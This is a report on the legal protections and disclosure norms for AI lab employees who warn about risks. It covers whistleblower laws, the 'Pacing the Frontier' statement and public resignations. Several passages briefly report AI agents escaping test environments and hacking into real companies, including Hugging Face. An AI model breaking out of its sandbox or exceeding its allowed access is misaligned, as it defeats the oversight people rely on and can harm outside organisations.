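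British law also protects a report only if it contains facts. A DeepMind engineer who writes only that a release was "reckless" has given an opinion, which isn't protected, but one who describes a failed test may be protected. Someone bound by a non-disparagement clause may therefore be safer revealing a confidential fact than making a general criticism. The law also doesn't protect reports that are themselves crimes, such as revealing official secrets, so it would be little help to someone who wanted to publish details of classified military work.

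The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Since 2 August 2026, these have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects a wider group than any of the American laws, including shareholders, job applicants and colleagues who help with a report. If an employer treats someone worse after they report a breach, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons.

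The directive covers breaches of the law rather than dangers, which is the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about, but the AI Act appears to narrow it. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include threats to public health and safety. A company that releases a dangerous model without proper precautions may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee can report it on that basis.

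A worker in the EU can go public if an authority fails to take appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. These rights depend on national courts, so they would probably do little for someone a lab fires in San Francisco, even if the model is sold in Paris. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous channel for reports about the AI Act. People outside Europe can also use it, but their protection is much less certain.

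### The federal bill

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any business, not just frontier developers. They could report three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
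- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

Under the bill, the danger would not have to break any law or involve a minimum number of deaths. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies describes the kind of security weakness the bill is meant to cover. He could safely send it to people "working for the employer", but a court might have to decide whether that includes members of a company's board.

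Protection would cover disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, and managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists, evaluators such as METR, or the general public.

Employees would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first (U.S. Senate).

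The bill does not define "back pay", and for lab employees much would depend on whether courts counted unvested equity as part of it. Suppose the hypothetical employee with $2 million in unvested equity also earns a salary of $400,000 and wins the case 18 months after being dismissed. Double back pay on the salary would be $1.2 million. If courts did not count the equity, the employee could win and still be poorer than if they had kept quiet, unless they recovered the equity by getting the job back or through other damages.

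The bill has made almost no progress. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action since senators introduced the bill and, the same day, referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The matching House bill, H.R. 3460, has not become law either. Twenty-two organisations wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, but this has apparently not been enough (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats take over the majority, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

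Whistleblower protection could also pass as part of a larger bill. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. It is unclear whether that bill will protect whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that Congress should widen its current proposals, and points out that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection when he risked his equity.

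A federal law would also give employees more certainty than SB 53, whose protections may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What have companies promised?

AI labs can promise more than the law requires, and some have. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in 2024, lets employees report problems to managers, the legal department or an anonymous hotline, and confirms that they may go to government agencies. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was still the only leading lab with a full published policy in the summer of 2025.

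Anthropic made narrower promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously report violations of the policy, and Anthropic said it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns in public. That promise partly meets the signatories' first request, and few other labs have published anything similar. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI stated that employees had whistleblower protections for raising imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, but it gave hardly any detail.

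Since January 2026, large developers in California have had to provide covered employees with an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. They must also tell covered employees about their rights, but they don't have to publish their policies, so recruits still can't easily compare labs' channels before accepting a job.

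No leading lab appears to have accepted the signatories' request to protect staff who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. Achiam's objection helps explain why. A company that made this promise would have to let each employee judge when the other routes had failed, and an employee who judged wrongly could not take the information back.

A company's promise is also harder to enforce than a statute. The company can usually rewrite its own policy, and the people who investigate a complaint often report to the executives it is about. OpenAI's published policy did not prevent the dispute over its dismissals in October 2026 or settle what the three researchers had been free to tell METR.

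### A worked example: three ways to raise a concern

A hypothetical researcher tests biological risks at a large frontier developer in San Francisco. Her tests show that a new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. The company plans to release it with filters that block such requests. She thinks people will bypass the filters within weeks, which could lead to an attack that kills thousands. The company has followed its published safety framework and described her results accurately, so the release is lawful.

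**She reports it inside the company.** Testing for this kind of risk is her job, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. SB 53 protects her if she tells her manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Her protection is much less clear if she posts her results on a company-wide Slack channel, because most people reading it have no such authority.

She can use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that the danger is real, but protection from retaliation requires the higher standard of "reasonable cause". LawAI points out that an employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under this part of SB 53, because her belief was sincere but not reasonable. This researcher should meet both standards because she has test results to support her, though a colleague who had only heard rumours about the tests might not.

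**She reports it to the authorities.** She can go to California's attorney general or a federal authority without telling the company first, and the company can't use her confidentiality agreement to stop her. She should choose the recipient carefully, because SB 53 lists the people to whom she can report a danger that breaks no law. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on that list, although it receives companies' own incident reports. METR isn't on it either, even if it understands her results better than any official would.

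The law would protect her job, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to delay the release, so her report may achieve nothing. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company hasn't broken the law, according to LawAI, and no federal authority has established that these risks are its responsibility.

California's whistleblower protections don't cover an AI lab employee who publishes her test results. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes SB 53 as covering employees who warn the public, but the statute doesn't list the public or the press among the recipients of protected disclosures. Her employer can dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

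If she gives only her opinion and facts that are already public, she hasn't broken that agreement. The company can probably still dismiss her, because most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government rather than private companies. A California law that bars employers from controlling employees' political activities might help if her post called for new regulation, but relying on it would be risky with $2 million in unvested equity at stake.

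An earlier report to the attorney general would help her a little. If the company fired her after both the report and the post, she could argue that the report had contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her for the post alone, which might not be hard if the post contained confidential results.

Small changes to the example make a large difference:

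| If instead... | What changes |
|---|---|
| she is a contractor | She probably loses SB 53's protection; New York's general law would still cover her if she worked there |
| she designs the chat window | She is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53 doesn't protect her for reporting a lawful danger |
| the company misdescribed her test results | Any employee who knows this can report it to a government agency as a violation of SB 53 |
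| she expects the attack to kill 40 people and injure nobody else | The risk is too small for SB 53, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| she works in London | A public post could be protected if she had raised the problem with her employer first and it was reasonable to go public |

The third change is probably the most useful to employees in practice. A researcher who can't prove that a release is dangerous may be able to prove that the company's public description of it is misleading, and more of her colleagues can safely support her.

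## What do joint statements and public resignations tell the public?

US law offers little protection to a lab employee who warns the public rather than an official. An employee can still sign a joint statement or resign publicly without revealing anything confidential. More than a thousand employees signed one statement in July 2026, and six weeks later one researcher's resignation probably became the most widely read warning anyone at a lab had written.

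### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people learn to understand or control them. They said society might need to buy time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

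The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, although ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), suggests that they did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

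Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement's website gives each signatory's employer and often their job. Anyone can check a named signatory against a public profile, but readers have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. The organisers evidently knew the identities of some signatories listed without their real names. An OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" signed with a real name, and said the organisers listed the pseudonym because they thought it was cooler.

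The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them (24%) anonymous. Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed, using slightly later signatory counts and LinkedIn staff numbers. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signatories in the copy of 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
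|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

The Google percentage is probably too high, because Trask seems to have divided the number of signatories from all of Google by the number of staff at Google DeepMind alone. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

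Nearly half the signatories in the first copy of the list worked at Anthropic, so the list represents the industry unevenly. About 96% of staff at the three largest employers had not signed by the first evening, though many may not have heard about it yet. The signatories include recruiters and salespeople, whose views on automated research deserve no special weight, but they also include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who are among the people best placed to judge how close automated research is.

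### Did the signatories mention their stakes?

When akrolsmir copied the list, 70 signatories had added personal comments, and none mentioned their own equity or pay. A Google Cloud security executive came closest, warning against letting "the demands of capital markets" alone shape AI. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

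Anthropic had confidentially submitted its draft prospectus eight weeks earlier, so its 533 signatories had more reason than usual to think about the share price. Still, the omission is fairly minor, because the website lists each signatory's employer and most readers can guess that someone who works at Anthropic owns part of the company.

Readers were less likely to guess that an employer had worked on the text. Sam Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatures may still be sincere, but people who took the statement for a spontaneous staff protest were mistaken, at least about OpenAI.

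### How much does a signature show?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed the statement. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it on the day it came out. In June, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the company's chief executive. By contrast, the four current OpenAI employees behind the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 signed anonymously.

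Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a given researcher is seriously worried about automated AI research. With the chief executive's name on the list, 60% of worried researchers would sign, and 20% of the others, perhaps to be agreeable. A signature should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 75%. If management had opposed the statement, perhaps only 10% of the worried researchers and 0.5% of the others would have signed. The list would have been far shorter, but each signature would have raised the reader's estimate to about 95%.

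The real signatures probably fall somewhere in between. Many people must have signed before the companies announced their endorsements, and it is unclear how many knew that their executives would join them. Stan mentions no endorsement from Google, so signing may have taken more courage there. One Google signatory, Swante Scholz, wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". A quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous despite the endorsements, which suggests that some still expected negative consequences, if only unwelcome attention online.

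Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang signed the statement by name about nine weeks before OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI had endorsed the statement, so it probably didn't dismiss them for signing it.

The cautious wording also made the statement easier to sign. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised it clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced. The statement opens by saying that a good future "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a feeble description of a disagreement over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If experts disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would close immediately. He also suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make the public think of the recent hacking incidents, while many signatories meant human extinction.

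Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a demand to stop would have lost signatories. He is probably right, but the ambiguity means that a signature shows only the minimum that the signer believes. In their comments, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell described the industry's project as "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam, who had objected to the "Right to Warn" letter, signed this one while hoping that any new powers would not be excessive.

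### Why can a cheap statement still matter?

John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic would each support a slower schedule if the other company adopted one too. If each group believes that the other wants to race, both will keep quiet. A public list with hundreds of names from each company corrects that belief, as long as people don't usually sign statements they reject. This is true even if the signers gave up nothing by signing.

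Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, made the same argument and extended it to China. The list gives much weaker support for the argument about China, because it contains hardly any evidence about what Chinese developers think.

Politicians are another audience. An anonymous Anthropic signatory wrote that many people outside the labs still thought AI's capabilities "might be marketing", while people inside were debating whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or four. This is useful to know if accurate, but outsiders can't check an unnamed person's account of a private debate. The statement contains no test results, so legislators can learn from it that many insiders are worried, but it doesn't give them the evidence to decide whether the insiders are right.

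### Would the leading companies gain from a slowdown?

Some critics suspected the signatories of hyping their products or seeking rules that would protect their companies. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he guessed that the suspicion came partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if people in the industry really believed things were this serious.

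His testimony is some evidence against a cynical plot, but sincere people can have conflicts of interest too. His guess about the critics' motives doesn't show that they are wrong, because they could be frightened and still be right.

Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on which companies it applies to. If governments halved the speed of development for a year at a lab six months ahead of its rival, but didn't limit the rival, the lead would disappear, because the leader would make six months' worth of progress while the rival made twelve. If the limit applied to both, the lead would grow to a year, because the rival would need that long to reach the leader's present position. The signatories didn't specify which kind of limit they meant.

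Anthropic's other lobbying that week gave critics some reason to suspect self-interest. On 24 July, Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign, and that three days later it called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train models on the outputs of other developers' models. Anthropic also said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Slowing frontier development and stopping competitors from copying frontier models would together suit a company in the lead, but they would also suit one that sincerely feared the spread of dangerous models.

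However, investors have paid for rapid growth. Axios attributed about 40% of the stock market's value to enthusiasm for AI, and an effective slowdown could hurt the shares many signatories own. Schulman's startup, which is much smaller than OpenAI, would have little to gain from rules that kept the companies in their current ranking. Self-interest is therefore a weak explanation for most individual signatures. It is a more serious worry when companies help design the limits, as OpenAI has said it hopes to do.

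### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* while at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned in a post on X and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood them and raced anyway. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

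The next day Coxon disclosed his finances in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its equity begins to vest after six, so he left with no Anthropic equity. He still held equity in OpenAI. He said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which was true, but his OpenAI equity gave him a stake in the industry and in one of Anthropic's rivals.

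He gave no amounts, but if Anthropic had promised him, say, $4 million in equity over four years, he would have given up the first six months' worth, $500,000, by leaving two months early. Most people who only wanted a better job, or attention, would have waited. But he would have lost the equity even if he had left without a word. Once he had decided to go, he lost much less by publishing the post, mainly his chances of working at a lab again. The lost equity is therefore strong evidence that he badly wanted to leave, and slightly weaker evidence about why.

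Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that he considered the safety work real but inadequate to the pressure. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore a judgement about taking part in the race at all. Anthropic could dispute that judgement, but could not refute it with a document or test result.

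His post contained little new information. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that this one differed in its reach. The post had over 150 million views within about two days, according to another Fortune article (2026), which criticized it for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

### Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who stayed

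Coxon's most important factual claim was about what his colleagues believed, which outsiders could not check. Two of those colleagues then confirmed it in public. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who had criticised xAI's Grok 4 release the year before, agreed that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. He wrote that developers kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that they had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

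Their posts arguably told the public more than the resignation did. A disgruntled former employee might exaggerate what colleagues think, but these two were describing their own views, under their own names, while still employed by Anthropic. The writer Cal Newport found the responses more shocking than Coxon's post, and titled his reaction *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

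Two people are still a tiny sample of about 5,300 employees, and both work on safety, which tends to attract people who worry about AI. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan. Hubinger's estimate is therefore less unusual than it sounds, though researchers outside the company could be making the same mistakes.

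Marks's claim that senior employees worry most is harder to assess. The list of signatories seems to fit the claim, since Mowshowitz observed that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. But he also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, which would produce the same pattern. An anonymous staff survey broken down by seniority would test the claim properly.

The easiest of Marks's statements to check was that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. PBS noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced such incidents that summer, so the best-supported part of the warning was already public.

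### Mrinank Sharma, Zoë Hitzig and Alex Turner

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, was one of two researchers who resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. He posted a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises. He wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. He may have had good reasons to omit specifics, including his confidentiality agreement, but readers could not tell whether he had seen something alarming at Anthropic or had grown unhappy with the state of the world.

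Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, explained her resignation in *The New York Times*. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, to which users had confided an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the adverts and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that Hitzig predicted the company would come under strong financial pressure to override its own rules. The adverts were public, so she revealed no secret, but readers can check her prediction by watching whether OpenAI changes those promises.

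Alex Turner's account of leaving Google DeepMind, published that summer, contains far more detail. Turner, a research scientist, had spent months trying to stop Google from giving the Pentagon its AI without binding limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also sent Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal of his own for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who by Turner's account never evaluated the proposal. Senior managers assured Turner that Google would not sign such a deal, but in April the press reported that it had signed one.

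Turner was careful about what he published. He described asking Dean for a lunch meeting and what he hoped to get from it, but not what Dean said there. He had told the signatories that the petition was not public, so he repeated only parts that had already appeared in the press. He left several sympathetic senior colleagues unnamed. During the campaign, he refused to talk to journalists, even off the record.

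These choices protected people who had trusted him but left a gap in his argument. Turner inferred that Dean had probably never threatened to resign over the Pentagon deal, because the final contract contained no binding limits. But Dean might have made the threat without success, and the lunch conversation might have helped readers judge. Dean left Google by early August. Turner added this to his account and noted that no public information linked the departure to the deal.

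Turner was unemployed when he wrote his criticism of Google, and said he had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. That makes it harder to dismiss the criticism as an attempt to help a new employer.

### Which statements told the public most?

| Who | What was new | What it cost them | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* signatories | How many insiders wanted the option to slow down | Little, especially at Anthropic and OpenAI | The named signatures, yes; the reasons for concern, mostly no |
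| Coxon | Hardly anything about the companies' conduct | His job and all his Anthropic equity | Colleagues confirmed the beliefs he described |
| Hubinger and Marks | Their own estimates and doubts, as current staff | Nothing known, though they risked their jobs | Partly; a staff survey would help |
| Sharma | No specific fact | His job | No |
| Hitzig | No secret, but a clear prediction | Her job | Yes, by watching what OpenAI does |
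| Turner | How Google handled internal objections | His job, with no new one arranged | Partly; the people he named can dispute it |

In these cases, how much people gave up had little to do with how informative their statements were. Coxon probably gave up more than Hitzig, because Axios presumed that most earlier resigners had waited for their equity to vest, but Hitzig made the claim that is easier to test. Giving something up can show that a person is sincere, but it doesn't tell the public any facts the person left out.

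People who resign are also not representative of a lab's staff. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 200 of them consider it reckless. In one year, 30 of those 200 critics (15%) and 40 of the other 800 researchers (5%) leave. Critics make up 43% of the leavers, compared with 20% of the original staff. If the 40 others leave quietly, every leaver the public hears from will be a critic. The share of critics among the remaining staff falls slightly, to 18%, so reassurances from those staff are skewed too.

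Leaving a lab doesn't end a conflict of interest either. Miles Brundage expected policymakers to trust him more after he left OpenAI, but former staff may keep shares in the company they criticise or, like Todor Markov, join a competitor. Readers therefore need to know what equity a departing employee has kept and where they are going next. Coxon publicly disclosed both within about a day of resigning.

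## How do other professions handle the same conflict, and does disclosure help?

Jacob Coxon chose to reveal his shares, though probably no rule required him to. Medical researchers, economists and financial analysts, by contrast, must reveal certain interests when they publish, and employees are expected under US consumer law to mention their job when they recommend their employer's products.

To compare these rules, suppose an engineer at an AI lab writes on X: "I've spent a month with Heron and it's the safest model you can buy. Kestrel came out with almost no safety testing, which is reckless." Heron is her employer's model and Kestrel is a rival's. She names her employer in her profile but not in the post. She owns $4 million of her employer's shares, and her husband, who used to work for the rival, still owns $30,000 of its shares. Her company's communications team approved the post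 before she published it.

### Medical journals

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote the rules that many medical journals follow. Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires anyone who submits a manuscript "of any type or format", including an opinion piece, to disclose anything that might bias the work or look like a bias to others. The committee considers employment, shares and options among the ties most likely to damage a journal's credibility.

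Journal authors disclose conflicts of interest on a standard form. ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, a neurology journal's copy of the form's instructions, requires them to list ties with any organisation "whose interests may be affected by the content of the article". Most items cover the previous 36 months. The form sets no minimum amount, and authors don't have to give the value of a holding.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors used to ask authors to report potential conflicts of interest on its disclosure form. In *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020), the committee said it would instead ask for a list of relationships and let readers decide which ones mattered. This is a better approach because people rarely notice this kind of bias in themselves. An AI lab engineer filling in such a form would have to list her shares in the lab even if she were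 certain they had never influenced her.

ICMJE treats deliberate omission as misconduct, which can lead a journal to correct or retract an article. But the committee depends on journals to enforce its rules. ICMJE (2025) stopped maintaining its list of journals that claimed to follow its recommendations because many did not and it had no way to check.

The committee also tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their analysis or freedom to publish, and journals may ask to see sponsor agreements in confidence. Few lab researchers could meet that standard, because their employers can refuse permission to publish. ICMJE (2026) updated its guidance on sponsor agreements in January.

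### AI conferences

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the largest. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* requires researchers whose papers are accepted to list, in the final version, whoever supported the work during the 36 months before submission. They must also list other financial relationships from that period that people might think influenced the paper, "regardless of the amount of compensation".

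One large exception is that authors do not have to declare an organisation they have named as their primary affiliation. This seems reasonable, because the name already appears under the paper's title. But an OpenAI employee can therefore publish a paper about an OpenAI model without mentioning several million dollars of OpenAI shares, while a professor who once received $500 from OpenAI for a lecture has to declare the fee.

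The statement sets no penalty for omissions. NeurIPS is firmer about peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper. It warns that it may reject papers whose authors declare false conflicts to influence the choice of reviewers.

In its 2023 rules, ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, required authors to describe their employer's role in the "preparation, review, or approval of the manuscript" and in the decision to submit it. They also had to describe their financial interests in organisations that the paper might affect. Timnit Gebru's disputed paper appeared at this conference in 2021. If Google's other papers from that period had carried such a statement, readers would have learned that lawyers and communications staff had reviewed some of them, but not what those reviewers had changed.

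### Economics journals

The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* requires people who submit articles to its journals to name every interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in total over the past three years, including help in kind such as access to data. An interested party is anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake in the article. The policy also applies to an author's partner and close relatives, so it would cover ties like the ones Holden Karnofsky has through his wife.

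Authors must also disclose whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before they circulated it. AEA's *Disclosure Examples* confirms that this applies even if the reviewer only wants to protect confidential data. If financial support comes with a duty of secrecy, authors must disclose that the duty exists. Someone who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement before May 2024 would have had to break either the agreement or the journal's policy, because the agreement forbade signers from mentioning it.

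The AEA's examples also address Richard Ngo's worry that disclosure has no clear stopping point. An economist who writes about family planning need not disclose their religion, because the policy concerns material gain. In borderline cases, authors should ask whether they, their institution or a reasonable person would be embarrassed if a journalist later discovered the omission. The association encourages authors to disclose directly held shares worth more than $10,000 in companies in the sector they write about, but not shares held through a diversified fund.

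The American Economic Association can withdraw its acceptance of a paper, attach a public notice to one it has already published, and refer the author to its executive committee. It also "urges" economists to make the same disclosures in newspaper columns, broadcasts and testimony to legislators, but it has no similar way to enforce this.

### US consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has the rules that come closest to covering the engineer's post. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply to promotional messages that consumers are likely to take as the speaker's own opinion. Speakers must clearly disclose a connection to the seller if it could affect how much weight people give the message and a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. The Guides set no minimum value for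 such a connection.

One example in the guides is very similar to the invented post. An employee of a home robot company promotes the company's new product on a discussion board where nobody knows about the job. Under the guides, the employee should disclose the job, and the company should train its staff to make such disclosures.

FTC staff guidance also covers disclosures like the one in the engineer's profile: "Listing your employer on your profile page isn't enough." People who read only the post won't see it, and some who read the profile may not connect the company with the product. FTC staff also consider "#employee" too vague and suggest phrases like "my company's" instead. Listing an employer in a profile, the most common disclosure among lab employees, would therefore fail the FTC's test for a product recommendation.

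It's less clear whether she would have to mention her shares. In another example, a doctor praises an anti-snoring product in a television advertisement. Viewers would expect that the company paid the doctor, but not that the doctor owned part of it, so the advertisement should disclose the ownership. Many readers of AI news assume that lab staff own equity. If a significant minority of readers don't, she should disclose her shares for the same reason.

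By the FTC's reasoning, the sentence about Kestrel needs a disclosure too. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, a paid attack on a competitor is not an endorsement but can still be deceptive. FTC staff advise an influencer who has a contract with one skincare brand to disclose that contract when criticising another brand.

The guides are not law, but the FTC can bring cases over deceptive advertising. It usually pursues companies rather than individuals. Under a separate regulation, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, certain insiders who write reviews or testimonials must clearly disclose their relationship to the business. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

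All of this concerns selling, and an employee who posts that AI could kill everyone, or that Congress should reject a bill, isn't recommending a product in any ordinary sense. The FTC also has no authority over political advertisements.

### Financial analysts

Analysts at US brokerage firms publish opinions on which shares to buy. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees those firms, regulates what analysts say aloud as well as what they write. FINRA's *Research Analysts and Research Reports* covers public appearances in which an analyst offers an opinion on a company's shares. These include interviews, print articles, and talks or online forums with at least 15 people or one journalist present.

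The analyst must then disclose any financial interest that they or anyone in their household has in the company, and its form, such as shares or options. Even one share counts, but the analyst does not have to reveal the size of the holding. They must also disclose whether their firm owns 1% or more of the company's shares, and any other material conflict they know about. Firms must keep records of these appearances for three years.

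FINRA punishes violations, though not always heavily. In November 2025 Deutsche Bank's US brokerage agreed to pay $2.5 million over missing disclosures in about 110,000 research reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank Settles Finra Conflict Claims for $2.5 Million* (2025). The payment comes to about $23 a report. The bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations, which covered nearly two decades.

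### The rules applied to the post

| Rule | Does it cover the post? | What she would have to disclose if it did |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No, because it isn't a manuscript | Her job and her shares |
| NeurIPS | No, because it isn't an accepted paper | Nothing about her employer, if she had named it as her affiliation |
| AEA | No, though the AEA urges economists to follow the policy elsewhere | Her job, the company's right to review the post and, preferably, both shareholdings |
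| FTC | Probably, because it recommends a product | That Heron is her company's model, in the post itself, and perhaps her shares |
| FINRA | No, because she isn't an analyst and gives no opinion on shares | Her own shares and her husband's |

She could satisfy all five with one 24-word sentence: "I work for Heron's maker and own shares in it, my husband owns shares in Kestrel's maker, and our communications team approved this post." Lack of space is therefore a poor reason to leave it out.

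Her readers still wouldn't know whether she owned $20,000 of shares or $4 million, since none of these rules requires her to disclose the amount. She could easily add a broad range, such as "more than $1 million", without publishing the exact figure.

### Why do scientific rules miss most AI commentary?

A journal can require authors to disclose their interests because authors want it to publish their work. Nobody has that power over a post, a podcast or a personal blog. Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks posted their warnings on X, and Leopold Aschenbrenner described his dismissal on a podcast. Joe Carlsmith disclosed a great deal in his online essay, though no editor could have required it.

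The rules can also fail to cover public discussion of a formal paper. AI researchers commonly post a paper online and promote it on social media months before a conference accepts it. NeurIPS authors add their disclosures only after acceptance, when the public argument may already be over.

The FTC's and FINRA's rules fit online debate better because they depend on who is speaking and to whom, rather than on the format, but they would be hard to copy. FINRA can enforce its rules because analysts need its registration to work, whereas anyone can work as an AI researcher without registering. The FTC regulates advertising, which US courts protect less strongly than opinions on danger or politics. A law requiring people to disclose their financial interests with every opinion about AI risk would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge.

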